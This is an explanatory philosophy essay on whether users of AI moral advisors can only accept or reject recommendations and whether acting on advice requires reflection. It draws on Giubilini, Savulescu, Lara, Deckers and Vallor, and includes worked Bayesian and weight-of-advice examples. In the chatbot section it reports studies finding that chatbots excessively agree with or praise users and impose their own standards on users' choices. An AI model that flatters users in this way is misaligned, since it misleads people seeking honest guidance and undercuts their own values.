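# Must a person accept or reject an AI system's moral recommendations, and what does reflective endorsement require?

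## How AI systems give moral advice and what is left to the user

A moral advisory system is software that tells a user what it would be right to do. Philosophers have designed several systems on paper only for this purpose. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now also give moral advice when asked, although their makers built them for many other tasks. Users can ask them anything from which eggs to buy to how much of their money to give away.

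Critics of these systems object that the user can only accept or reject a recommendation. They also object that a user who accepts one without reflection has not fully exercised moral agency, the capacity to judge what is right, act on that judgment and answer for it. These objections are often made together and are easy to mistake for one. Their force depends partly on the kind of system that gives the advice.

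The case for building AI systems that give moral advice starts from human shortcomings. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe a person who cares about the environment and has an empty cup to throw away. The person does not know what the cup is made of or whether a given bin goes to a recycling plant, and so often fails by their own standard. People also let bias override principles they consciously hold, and they sometimes lack the will to do what they have judged best. Software that gathers facts quickly and applies principles consistently would help most obviously with ignorance and bias.

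### Three kinds of system

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) sort the proposals by how much each leaves to the person.

The AI systems that leave the least to the user are called exhaustive systems, and they decide for people. The designer builds in a moral theory, and after that nobody, including the designer, needs to deliberate. The system might control behaviour directly, for example through a brain implant, or a machine or a government might penalise anyone who departs from its decisions. The idea comes from writers who expect impartial, tireless machines to reason about morality better than people do. According to Landes, Voinea and Uszkai in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024), Dietrich argued that such machines should eventually replace humanity, while Gips wanted them only to guide human decisions.

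An auxiliary advisor takes the user's values as input and recommends the action that best fits them. Lara and Deckers instead propose a Socratic assistant, which questions the user's reasoning and does not recommend an answer.

The complaint that a person must either accept or reject an AI system's recommendations applies only to the auxiliary advisor. A person whose implant carries out the machine's decisions cannot reject them, and a Socratic assistant makes no recommendations.

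### An advisor that works from the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu describe their auxiliary advisor in enough detail to follow a piece of advice from start to finish.

The AI system starts from the user's values. The user can state them directly, such as concern for animal welfare or fair pay for workers. Since many people have no moral theory they could write down, the software might instead ask what they consider right in various situations, work out rules from the answers and store them for later. Or the user can pick a ready-made set of principles. A Catholic expert might supply one set and a utilitarian philosopher another (utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good, counting everyone equally). This option suits someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure which principles apply when. That user contributes much less than one who answers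 questions, because they name a tradition and experts fill in what it requires.

Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a panel of moral experts who set fixed limits in advance on the values the software will work from. These "moral filters" would let the advisor serve people of many outlooks but prevent it from advising anyone to kill or steal, for example. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that killing or stealing is occasionally the right thing to do. The advisor would be unreliable in those cases, which they accept as long as users know about it.

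Next the system gathers the facts that matter given the user's values. For a user who cares about animals, it would check how nearby restaurants source their meat. For a strict utilitarian, it would estimate the expected utility of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

The software recommends the option that best meets the user's criteria, and could also show the runners-up, ranked by how closely they comply. The advice is conditional: if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do. Giubilini and Savulescu based the advisor on the work of the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by the reactions of an "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer has no particular person's standpoint, but their advisor judges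 from the user's because they want it to respect the user's autonomy. Its recommendations are therefore only as good as the user's principles. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice will sometimes lead users to revise those principles, but the design does not require them to.

An earlier design by Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, differs mainly at the first step, where the user chooses values from a long list and ranks them by importance. The system then recommends whatever accords with the ranking. It would also monitor conditions that impair moral judgment, such as lack of sleep, and track moral goals the user has set. One component would ask the user questions, such as whether they expect to feel shame or remorse afterwards. A single product could therefore be both an auxiliary advisor and a Socratic assistant, so the two categories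 are less distinct than the classification suggests.

O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, are doubtful about how far such a system could run on the user's own values. They list several ways for software to learn what a user cares about, including surveys, follow-up questions, feedback on past recommendations and inference from behaviour. With all of them, somebody else has decided which options the software considers and in what format it presents them, and no user could fully reconstruct those decisions. They knew of no app at the time that let users tailor its advice to their moral values in any fine-grained way, though some apps already steered people towards ethical restaurants and investments.

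One of Giubilini and Savulescu's own cases shows how demanding an auxiliary advisor's recommendations might be. A user wants to do the most good they can, impartially, and enters that as their governing value. Their filters do not rule out large donations. The advisor compares what the money would achieve if the user kept it with what it would achieve elsewhere, and recommends giving half of their income to charity. This surprises the user, who would previously have considered a gift of that size admirable but entirely optional. Yet the advice follows from a value they entered themselves, so they cannot dismiss it as someone else's morality, and it is too expensive to follow out of habit.

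### Asking a chatbot instead

Far more people now take such questions to a general chatbot than to anything resembling these designs. An Opinium poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, found that 21% use chatbots for personal guidance. Among Generation Z adults the figure was 42%, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. The figures are much higher among heavy AI users. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. But 43% of these participants used chatbots several times a day for some purpose, so the British poll is the better guide to the general public.

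Personal advice is a wider category than moral advice, and the moral part is hard to measure. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The researchers sorted these requests into nine subjects. Ethics was one, but it was not among the four largest (health, career, relationships and money), which together accounted for 76%. This probably understates the moral share, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. Someone asking whether they owe an estranged brother a loan might be counted under relationships or money.

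A chatbot differs from the auxiliary advisor at nearly every step. It has no declared list of the user's values, so it can only guess at them from the question, the user's account of the situation and the habits its developer trained into it, and sometimes it does not try. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, describes a pattern in which the chatbot judged users' spending, dating, drug use and careers without referring to what they valued. The users kept asking whether what they were doing was all right, and often adopted the chatbot's standards as their own.

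A chatbot can also err in the opposite direction, by siding with the user. Anthropic found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of the guidance conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. Siding with users is different from applying their values. Someone who values fairness but gives a one-sided account of a quarrel would, by their own standards, want the chatbot to point that out.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) separated requests for a verdict from requests for help in reaching one. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is requesting a verdict, while one who asks which factors bear on whether the criticism was fair is requesting help. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, over 90% of the requests to interpret people or judge conduct were for a verdict. In about 45% of the requests about which action to choose, a category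 that would include the charity question, users asked the chatbot to make the choice.

These counts measure how people phrase their questions, so they would miss a user who asks for a verdict and then argues with it. Still, the habit of asking for verdicts seems to be growing, and people are poor at noticing it. Cheng and colleagues also analysed the chat histories of 52 American volunteers and found that the share of verdict-seeking requests rose steadily between late 2022 and August 2026. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their own most frequent kind of request. Just six leaned towards wanting a chatbot to tell them what to do when they asked personal questions.

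Other people describe something closer to a conversation with a thoughtful friend. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions in which some users credited chatbots with helping them step back from their first emotional reaction to an ethical dilemma, while others doubted that AI should shape anyone's moral beliefs. A user can turn the same chatbot into a rough auxiliary advisor by typing in their values and asking for the best option, or into something like a Socratic assistant by telling it to ask questions and hold back its opinion.

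### Two claims about the user

A person can accept advice without deferring to it. Deferring means believing or doing something because an advisor says so, rather than because one has seen the reasons for oneself. Landes and colleagues give the example of two people deciding whether to go for a walk. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she defers. If he points at the window and she looks, she learns the same fact without deferring, even though she would not have looked without him. Similarly, the charity user defers if they give away half their income because the advisor said to, but not if the advisor's figures lead them to see why they should give that much.

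The accept-or-reject claim is that once an advisor has given its recommendation, the user can only accept or reject it. This claim concerns the user's options. The reflection requirement is that a user's moral agency stays intact only if the user reflects on the recommendation before acting on it. It concerns how the user arrives at an option, however many there are. Lara and Deckers raise a version of each against auxiliary advisors when they object that the user need only accept or reject the result and need not understand how it follows from the user's values.

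Even if the accept-or-reject claim is true and the charity advisor offers only two buttons, the user can still spend a month deliberating before pressing one. Jurors in a criminal trial usually have only two verdicts to choose from, and they are still expected to deliberate. But having only two options doesn't prove that the user must deliberate. Someone who has good evidence that the advisor is reliable, has chosen the governing value, and is ready to answer for the gift might press "accept" at once. Some philosophers would say that this person has acted as a full moral agent, and others would deny it. If the first group is right, the reflection requirement is false even though the accept-or-reject claim is true.

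A user can also have more than two options and still not reflect. Suppose the advisor recommends giving half of one's income but also shows its runners-up, one of which is to give a third. The user now has an option besides accepting or rejecting the recommendation, so the accept-or-reject claim is false. But they might choose the smaller figure only because it is cheaper, without considering whether it is right. If the reflection requirement is true, their moral agency has then suffered just as it would have if they had pressed "accept" unthinkingly. A designer can easily add options, but the user may give the longer list no more thought than the shorter one.

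The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the accept-or-reject claim by examining what a given system lets its users do and what they do with its advice. Experiments can show how often people reflect before acting on a recommendation, but not whether they must reflect to remain moral agents, because that depends on what moral agency requires.

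## The case that the user can only accept or reject

Lara and Deckers argue that an auxiliary advisor makes its user too passive. Once users have chosen their values, the only decision left to them is "whether or not to accept the result of the machine's deliberation". In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara repeats the point and adds that users who accept a recommendation will not have reached it by reflecting.

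The charity user, whose advisor recommended giving away half their income, seems able only to accept or reject the recommendation. They entered one value, and the advisor did the calculations.

Both papers are less concerned with how few choices this leaves than with who did the thinking. Put in order, their argument runs as follows:

1. Once the user has entered their values, the system does the deliberating.
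2. The user does not need to understand how the recommendation follows from those values.
3. So the user will not reflect on the recommendation.
4. So a user who accepts the recommendation does not identify with it, that is, has not made it their own by thinking it over.
5. So using the advisor does not strengthen the user's moral agency.

### What Lara means by autonomy

The fourth step depends on an account of autonomy that Lara gives earlier in the 2021 paper, while criticising proposals to improve people's morals with drugs. Some opponents say the drugs would take away the freedom to do wrong, but Lara does not rely on this objection. He cites Savulescu and Persson, who imagine a "God Machine" that lets people do as they please unless they are about to cause great harm or injustice. People under it would have fewer options, but Savulescu and Persson think they would still act freely,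 just as a person so honest that lying never crosses their mind is no less free than a liar.

Lara therefore defines autonomy differently, as self-determination, which has two parts. First, a person must identify with the values behind an action, and with the judgments that follow from those values, after giving them "some rational consideration". Second, they must have the confidence, resolve and self-control to act accordingly. Someone who concludes after long thought that they should give more to charity, but never does, has only the first part.

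On this account, limiting users to accepting or rejecting an advisor's recommendations cannot matter in itself. The claim that users face this limit supports Lara's argument only if the limit makes them think less.

The argument also doesn't show that the user lacks resolve, which is the second part of autonomy. Someone who gives away half their income on an advisor's recommendation shows resolve, even if they haven't reflected on it enough.

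The first part is harder to apply, because Lara does not say how much consideration is enough. Suppose the charity user has spent years thinking about whether they ought to do the most good they can, but no time on this particular recommendation. Lara asks people to examine both the value and the judgment derived from it, so he would presumably say that this user falls short. Yet he also allows that people can sometimes make decisions easier by following "simple, useful and justified guidelines for action". If a good rule of thumb can replace some of the deliberation, he needs a reason why a reliable advisor's recommendation cannot. One possible reason is that people can examine a simple rule before they adopt it, but cannot easily check an advisor's calculations.

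### A complaint about skill becomes a complaint about autonomy

Lara and Deckers wrote in 2019 that the user of an auxiliary advisor "does not lose their autonomy at any stage", since the values are the user's own. Their complaint was that a passive user's moral skills might not improve very much.

By 2021, Lara had made autonomy the main issue. He still grants that auxiliary advisors respect autonomy more than machines that decide for people or "nudges", which steer people by changing how their options are presented. But he doubts that the gain is significant, because the user need not reflect. He concludes that auxiliary advisors, like drugs, nudges and machines that decide for people, either reduce personal autonomy or at least fail to increase it, and that they are closer to controlling behaviour than to preparing people to make moral decisions.

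This is a much more serious charge, but the evidence for it has hardly changed. Both papers rest on the observation that users need not understand how the advice follows from their values. Lara adds that moral enhancement means making people more competent to make their own decisions autonomously, so an advisor that leaves their autonomy unchanged has failed to enhance them. But failing to enhance people is different from harming them, just as a bus that takes passengers to work without making them fitter does not injure them.

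Neither paper shows that people who use an auxiliary advisor end up less autonomous than people without one. The reflection requirement, that moral agency stays intact only if the user reflects, therefore goes further than the 2019 argument and most of what Lara defends in 2021.

The underlying disagreement is about what an advisor is for. Giubilini and Savulescu wanted to help people who fail by their own standards. If the aim is to correct those failures, an advisor can succeed without teaching its user anything, and the people who receive the charity user's money benefit whether or not the user learns. Lara and Deckers want users to act better only as a result of becoming better agents. Experiments on users could show which aim a given advisor achieves, but not which aim matters more.

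### From "need not understand" to "will not reflect"

The first step of the argument is only partly true. An auxiliary advisor does work out what follows from the user's values and the facts. But in Lara and Deckers' description of such a system, the user asks for advice and "considers" it before deciding. Considering advice is a form of deliberation, and they leave it out when they state their objection. Choosing the values can also take thought. Lara says that users can do this without reflecting, and no doubt some would. But users of Savulescu and Maslen's system must rank their values, and someone who takes that seriously will have to ask, for example, whether loyalty matters more to them than honesty.

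The second step is true of the designs as described, since nothing in them tests whether the user has followed the reasoning. Asking a priest or a well-informed friend doesn't include such a test either.

The third step is the weakest because it is a prediction about users that does not follow from the design. An advisor that lets people accept its recommendations unthinkingly does not make them do so. Some users may still think the recommendations through, and only studying users would show how many do. Lara himself presents the step as a forecast when he calls it "foreseeable" that users' moral abilities will not improve. Neither paper supports the step with a study of people using an advisor.

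The forecast is also probably right about some recommendations and wrong about others. Few people would ponder a recommendation to buy one box of eggs over another, but many would hesitate before giving away half their income.

One experiment gives the prediction some support. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice influenced people's judgments about a moral dilemma whether or not it came with an argument. But this doesn't show that people failed to reflect, since someone who receives only a verdict may think of reasons for it themselves.

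If users reflect very little, the cause might still be how the advisor presents its advice. Users might reflect more if the system showed its reasoning or made them wait a day before accepting, and it would still be an auxiliary advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu also deny that their design leaves the user as passive as the critics suppose.

### Taking the machine away

Lara and Deckers test whether an advisor has improved its user by imagining that the machine stops working. They suspect that the person's decisions would then be little better than they were at the start. Lara is more confident, and expects that people who lost their advisor would make the same decisions as before they had it.

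This is a good test of whether the advisor has taught the user anything, but a poor test of whether the decisions they made with its help were their own. Giubilini and Savulescu's environmentalist with the empty cup would fail it, because without the advisor they would be just as unsure what to do with the next cup, however carefully they had thought about why recycling matters. Someone who had memorised the advisor's past verdicts might pass without understanding any of them.

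Lara and Deckers predict that users will fail to improve. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raises the more worrying possibility that they will get worse, which she calls moral deskilling, by analogy with machinists whose skills lost their value when factories automated. Lara and Deckers cite her only against systems that take over moral decisions entirely, but her argument also applies to people who approve or reject what a machine proposes.

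Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, makes this argument about soldiers and automated weapons. Following Aristotle, she holds that people acquire virtues by practice. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance from an honest person, until they can see for themselves what honesty requires in a new situation. Soldiers likewise learn when to use force, and how much, by making those decisions. If a weapon selects the targets and a human only approves or vetoes them, the human exercises a much narrower set of skills. They may have a fraction of a second to respond, and may be supervising dozens or hundreds of machines at once. Supervisors also need practice in making such decisions to be fit to overrule them, and they don't get that practice when the machines decide.

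The charity user is not under the same time pressure, but the point about practice still applies. It makes the accept-or-reject claim more troubling than Lara and Deckers do, because a user who leaves all deliberation to an advisor for ten years may no longer be able to tell when to reject its recommendations, even though they still have the option.

Vallor's account also provides a basis for a reply. If learners begin by following someone else's guidance, acting on an advisor's recommendations might be the first stage of acquiring a virtue. A person who gives generously because the software recommends it may come to see why generosity is good. Vallor doubts that autonomous weapons could serve as models for people in this way, because they respond too fast and their "cognitive architecture" is too unlike a human's. Those doubts apply less clearly to a chatbot that explains its recommendations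 in ordinary language. She also suggests that AI could help soldiers by giving them better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or by showing them how well their habits match their ideals. Auxiliary advisors would do similar things for civilians.

Vallor later extended the argument to robots that care for the sick and elderly. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) summarizes her general point as saying that people risk losing moral skills when a technology gives them fewer chances to practice those skills or deprives them of feedback. The article accepts much of this but objects that if virtue is a skill individuals cultivate deliberately, then people who lose it seem to be to blame for choosing the wrong technology. It argues that this is unfair because nobody chooses their technology free of social and cultural pressure. It defends a Confucian view instead, on which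 people become virtuous by taking part in a community's shared rituals. On that view, a society's customs for consulting moral advisors might matter more than whether a particular user stops to think.

### Evidence that people lose skills

Vallor calls it an empirical question whether a given technology causes deskilling. The *TWCF Project Description*, an undated research plan from the Australian National University, likewise proposes to test the empirical claims behind the moral deskilling argument. Because the technology is so new, it proposes experiments rather than waiting for a study that follows people over time.

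Recent experiments have run a test very like Lara and Deckers's, but with arithmetic, reading and puzzles. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant, then took it away without warning. In the largest of their three experiments, with 585 people in the final analysis, participants worked through 11 fraction problems with or without the assistant and then did three more alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked unaided. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

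How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the larger experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about as many as the people who had no assistant. Lara and Deckers would expect this result if the harm comes from leaving the reasoning to the machine. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, even though they did about equally well on a test beforehand.

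*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone.

None of these experiments concerns moral judgment. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) surveyed 937 papers and found that the work on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) does measure moral reasoning, and its results are more hopeful. People discussed moral questions in groups, and the researchers scored how well they supported their claims with reasons or qualifications. Groups with a supportive AI teammate averaged 0.86, compared with 0.76 for groups without AI. A contrarian AI teammate made no difference. But the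 researchers scored these discussions while the AI was present, so the results do not show how the participants would have reasoned after losing it.

The results for fractions may not carry over to morality. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and they tested people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or builds up. Their comparison group also spent the session practising. People who ask an advisor how much to give to charity lose practice only if they would otherwise have thought hard about it, rather than giving the same £10 a month as always. And the participants who practised alone saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People can seldom check their moral decisions this way, so they may learn less from working through them unaided than from practising fractions.

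### Values that go unquestioned

Lara and Deckers's second complaint is that an auxiliary advisor treats the user's values as fixed and bases its recommendations on them. It does not encourage a user who ranks loyalty above honesty to ask whether that ranking is right. Users can change their values whenever they like, but Lara and Deckers doubt that many will. They point to Savulescu and Maslen's admission that using their advisor might encourage deference instead of "deeper reflection". They also predict that people, who are already reluctant to change their moral values, will become more reluctant if they believe that their decisions rest on advice from a reliable machine.

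The complaint also applies to disagreements between people. Giubilini and Savulescu hoped their advisor would help users reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person has revised their principles or their judgments about cases so that the two fit together. A Catholic could bring their judgments into line with Catholic teaching, and could also weigh that teaching against other outlooks. Lara and Deckers find it hard to see how this weighing would happen, since each version of the advisor applies only its own set of values. A Catholic and a utilitarian with separate advisors might both become more consistent without coming closer to agreement.

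This complaint has a firmer basis in the designs than the first, because an auxiliary advisor can do its whole job without prompting the user to reconsider a value. It is less fair to Savulescu and Maslen, whose system would include a component that questions the user. Their admission is also about what might happen, not a result they were reporting.

The prediction about reliable machines could be backwards. Suppose the charity user cannot bear to give away half their income. If they distrust the advisor, they can blame its calculations without questioning their values. But if they trust the calculations, they must give the money, admit to falling short of their own standard, or ask whether they really believe that they should do the most good they can. The more reliable they think the machine is, the harder that question is to avoid. But this only happens when the advice is unwelcome. A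 user who ranks their own family's comfort far above the needs of strangers may get agreeable recommendations for years and never have a reason to reconsider that ranking.

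## Whether advice leaves the user more than two responses

Giubilini and Savulescu expected their advisor to sometimes give unwelcome advice, and they saw this as an advantage. People need an advisor partly because their intuitions are unreliable, so some of its recommendations should conflict with those intuitions. The charity case is their example of how a user might respond to such a conflict.

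A user advised to give away half their income can conclude that doing so is a duty after all. They can keep their old judgment that it is optional and weaken the principle behind the advice, for instance with an "easy rescue" utilitarianism, on which people should do the most good they can as long as the sacrifice is not too great. They can decide that utilitarianism is too demanding and adopt another moral theory or a mixture of several. Or they can follow a weaker version of the advice and give a third of their income. If the advisor also ranks the next-best options, it may list the smaller gift from the start.

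If users can do all this, Lara and Deckers's claim that users can only accept or reject the system's advice is wrong about the design they had in mind.

### Reflective equilibrium

A person can move towards reflective equilibrium by changing a judgment, a principle or a whole theory. John Rawls proposed the method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains how it works. A person starts from "considered" judgments, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. They look for principles that fit and explain those judgments, and where the two conflict they revise one or the other. Someone who keeps an attractive principle and gives up a conflicting judgment "bites the bullet".

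In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to the judgments they began with, making only minor corrections. In a wide one, the person must consider many rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Every judgment is open to revision, and Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete this process.

Giubilini and Savulescu define narrow and wide equilibrium slightly differently. For them, narrow equilibrium is coherence within one moral outlook, and wide equilibrium comes from weighing several outlooks against each other. A user who remains a utilitarian and decides that giving half is a duty after all has moved towards narrow equilibrium. Users start moving towards wide equilibrium when they ask whether utilitarianism is true.

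The charity user's intuition is a poor starting point by Rawls's standard, because they stand to lose half their income if the advisor is right. Their intuition may still be correct, but they could test it by asking whether a stranger with the same salary and the same principle would have a duty to give half.

Giving a third fits the method less neatly. If the user still believes they ought to do the most good they can, and still trusts the advisor's figures, their principle requires giving half. By giving a third, they come closer to their own standard than before but still fall short of it. To reach equilibrium, they would need a principle that supports the smaller gift. Easy rescue utilitarianism might, if giving more than a third would cost the user too much, but they would need a reason for drawing the line there besides their willingness to pay that much.

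Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the user's approval of the advice shows little, because the user judges it by the same moral criteria that produced it. They rely on surprise to avoid this circularity. When a recommendation strikes the user as unacceptable, the reaction comes from an intuition that the entered criteria did not capture, and the user has to think about both the intuition and the criteria. Relying on surprise limits their reply, because agreeable advice prompts no revision and advice about everyday errands will seldom conflict with anyone's moral convictions.

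They also think people are bad at weighing moral outlooks against each other unaided, because research suggests that liberals and conservatives rely on different intuitions that reasoning can barely influence. This is a reason to want outside help, but also to doubt that one startling recommendation would be enough.

### An advisor that infers the user's values

Both philosophers later contributed to a proposal that drops the fixed list of values. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained further on material about one person. The user would choose the material, which might include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas and records of behaviour. The proposal rests on the idea that people learn what they value partly from what they do, and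 that others sometimes notice the pattern in a person's actions before that person does.

This system, called iSAGE, would tell users which values their past choices suggest they put first, and which option a person with those values would probably choose. It would also state its confidence and the factors it relied on. In the paper's example, Alex cares deeply about family but has started a job with long hours and frequent travel. The system reads Alex's calendar and email, finds that the gaps between family visits are growing, and suggests scheduling video calls. It also points out that career seems to have overtaken family among Alex's priorities over the past year, so Alex can consider whether that change is welcome.

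Giubilini and colleagues say that users can accept or reject the system's evaluation, but argue that even a user who rejects it will have to ask whether the description fits, and will learn something by asking. This is plausible, because a system that infers values also gives its user a description of those values to disagree with. The charity user typed in their own principle and cannot object that the software got it wrong, but Alex can reply that the visits became rarer because flights became more expensive, and that family matters as much as ever.

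However, a forecast of what someone like Alex would choose is not yet a reason to choose it. A person who has given £10 a month for ten years closely resembles others who give that amount, and a system that only extrapolated from their record would recommend that they keep giving £10 a month. The proposal partly addresses this by having the system point out gaps between users' professed values and how they live. Users could then change either one. The system is then more like a Socratic assistant, because it no longer recommends an action.

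The design was untested when its authors published it, and they list several ways it could go wrong. An environmentalist who learns how far they have fallen short might give up on the cause, and other users might lose confidence in their own account of themselves. The system's predictions might also become self-fulfilling. If Alex treats what the system says about career and family as a settled fact about who Alex now is, Alex may never consider disagreeing with it.

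### Whether users would revise anything

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) use psychology to examine Giubilini and Savulescu's original advisor. They agree with Lara and Deckers that nothing in the design requires users to reflect on the advice, but they deny that users can only accept it passively. A user might accept everything without thinking, accept only what suits them, ignore the advice or get a second opinion.

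They compare the user to a young man described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who is torn between going to war and staying with a mother who lives only for him. If he consults a priest, he already knows roughly what that priest will say, so in choosing an advisor he has partly chosen the answer. He must still decide whether to follow the advice after hearing it. A person therefore makes moral choices before the recommendation, when deciding whether to ask and whom to trust, and again after it. The charity user made one of these choices by entering a utilitarian value instead of a Catholic one.

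But users may not use these extra options well. Liu and colleagues expect them to engage in motivated reasoning, accepting information that suits their outlook and finding fault with the rest. Psychologists have found this tendency in people's views on climate change, evolution and refugees, and one set of studies found it in people's willingness to act on an AI system's verdicts. Liu and colleagues therefore predict that users will follow advice they like and dismiss advice they don't, which would reduce the advisor to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". If the software also learned from what each user accepted, it would offer more advice of the same kind and might strengthen prejudices it was supposed to correct.

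This is a serious problem for Giubilini and Savulescu, because motivated reasoning would let users dismiss advice meant to make them reconsider. Still, the prediction concerns how often people will reconsider their values and leaves open whether they can. The evidence for it also comes mostly from disputes in which people had taken sides long before anyone advised them. A user who chose a principle last week and has just learned what following it would mean giving up may be less attached to it.

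Liu and colleagues add that users will judge the advice with the same biases that made them need it. That is true, but the advice may still reduce the effect of those biases. People sometimes pick a restaurant because its name or the colour of its sign suggests healthy or ethical food. If an advisor told them plainly where the meat comes from, they would have to overlook that statement to choose in the same way.

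People often recognise an answer that they could not have found, as when someone stuck on a crossword clue sees at once that the solution fits. A further objection to moral advice overlooks this. It holds that nobody can tell good advice from bad without already knowing what good advice is, in which case they don't need the advisor. The same reasoning would imply that the person stuck on the clue could not recognise the solution. The charity user could never have estimated what their money would achieve abroad, but given the estimate, they can see what follows from their principle.

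The same paper denies that people have a stable set of values to enter. Priorities shift with the situation, and one event, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder, can change them quickly. A user may therefore reject a recommendation because it rests on priorities they entered earlier and no longer hold. The advisor may have applied the old entry perfectly, but the user needs to update it.

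### What "reject" leaves out

Because the advice is conditional on the user's principles, the reasoning in the charity case has three parts:

1. The principle: I ought to do the most good I can, counting everyone equally.
2. The conditional: if I ought to do that, then given the facts, I ought to give away half my income.
3. The conclusion: I ought to give away half my income.

The user supplied the principle and the advisor worked out the conditional. Accepting both commits a person to the conclusion, so anyone who cannot accept the conclusion must give up the principle or the conditional, and logic does not determine which.

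A user who keeps the conditional and gives up the principle has learned that the principle demands more than they think morality does. A user who keeps the principle and denies the conditional still believes they must do the most good they can, but thinks the advisor was mistaken that this means giving away half their income. Perhaps the advisor overestimated what the charities achieve, or was not told that the user supports an elderly parent. Perhaps it ignored the risk that someone who gives that much will be worn out within a year and stop giving.

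Both users press "reject", but they should behave differently afterwards. The user who gave up the principle should expect new advice about their career, holidays and everything else that depended on that principle. The user who denied the conditional should correct the facts and ask again, and the new answer might be 40% or 60%.

The software cannot distinguish these users from the button press alone, which makes the drift that Liu and colleagues fear more likely. If it treats every rejection as evidence of the user's values, it will gradually drop whichever values are inconvenient, even when the user was only disputing a figure.

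The conditional is also ambiguous. It could mean that holding a principle is enough to make the action right for whoever holds it. In that case, a person sincerely committed to revenge ought to take revenge, and only the moral filters would stop the advisor from recommending it. More plausibly, it means that holding the principle while refusing the action is inconsistent, and that a person can end the inconsistency by changing either. On this reading, giving up the principle can be as proper a response to the advice as giving the money. But someone who abandons a principle only because it has turned out to be expensive may still be wrong, even though they are now consistent.

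### Believing the advice and acting on it

The word "accept" also covers both believing advice and acting on it. A person can believe that they ought to give half without doing it, or give half while doubting that they have to. Belief comes in degrees, too.

Suppose the charity user starts with a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.3 that morality requires them to give half. Suppose also that the advisor says "required" in 80% of the cases where such a gift really is required and in 30% of the cases where it is not. Bayes' rule gives the credence they should have after hearing "required":

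(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

The 0.24 is the probability that the gift is required and the advisor says so. The remaining 0.21 of the 0.45 is the probability that the gift is not required but the advisor says it is. The user first thought they probably had no such duty and now thinks it slightly more likely than not that they do, without having accepted or rejected the advice.

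Someone in this position can reasonably suspend judgment and look for more evidence. They might ask for the advisor's reasons and discover that the whole estimate depends on one charity's figures. They might also consult a second advisor. If that advisor is just as reliable and reaches its verdict independently, hearing "required" again would raise the user's credence to about 0.75, while "not required" would lower it to about 0.25. A second opinion adds little without that independence, as when the user asks the same chatbot twice or asks a priest they chose for his views on generosity.

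The user must still decide what to do with the money. With a credence of 0.53, they might give half to be safe, give less while they look into it, or keep everything for now. When the answer is a quantity, researchers can measure how far advice has moved it by calculating the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first answer towards the advisor's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Suppose the user would have given 10% of their income, the advisor recommends 50%, and they settle on 33%:

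(33 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 23 / 40 ≈ 0.58

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If this user could only accept or reject the advice, they would have to reject it, even though it more than tripled their gift.

A person's belief and action can also move by different amounts. A user might become fully convinced that they ought to give half, but bring themselves to give only a third. If their first belief was also that 10% was right, the weight of advice is 1 for the belief and 0.58 for the gift. An experimenter who recorded only the gift would conclude that the advisor had only partly persuaded them.

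### What the advice is evidence for

The Bayesian example assumed that the advisor is more likely to say "required" when the gift really is required. But an auxiliary advisor takes the user's principle as given, so it would recommend the same gift to a committed utilitarian whether utilitarianism is true or false. Suppose it would say "required" 80% of the time either way. The user's credence then stays at 0.3, because 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.3.

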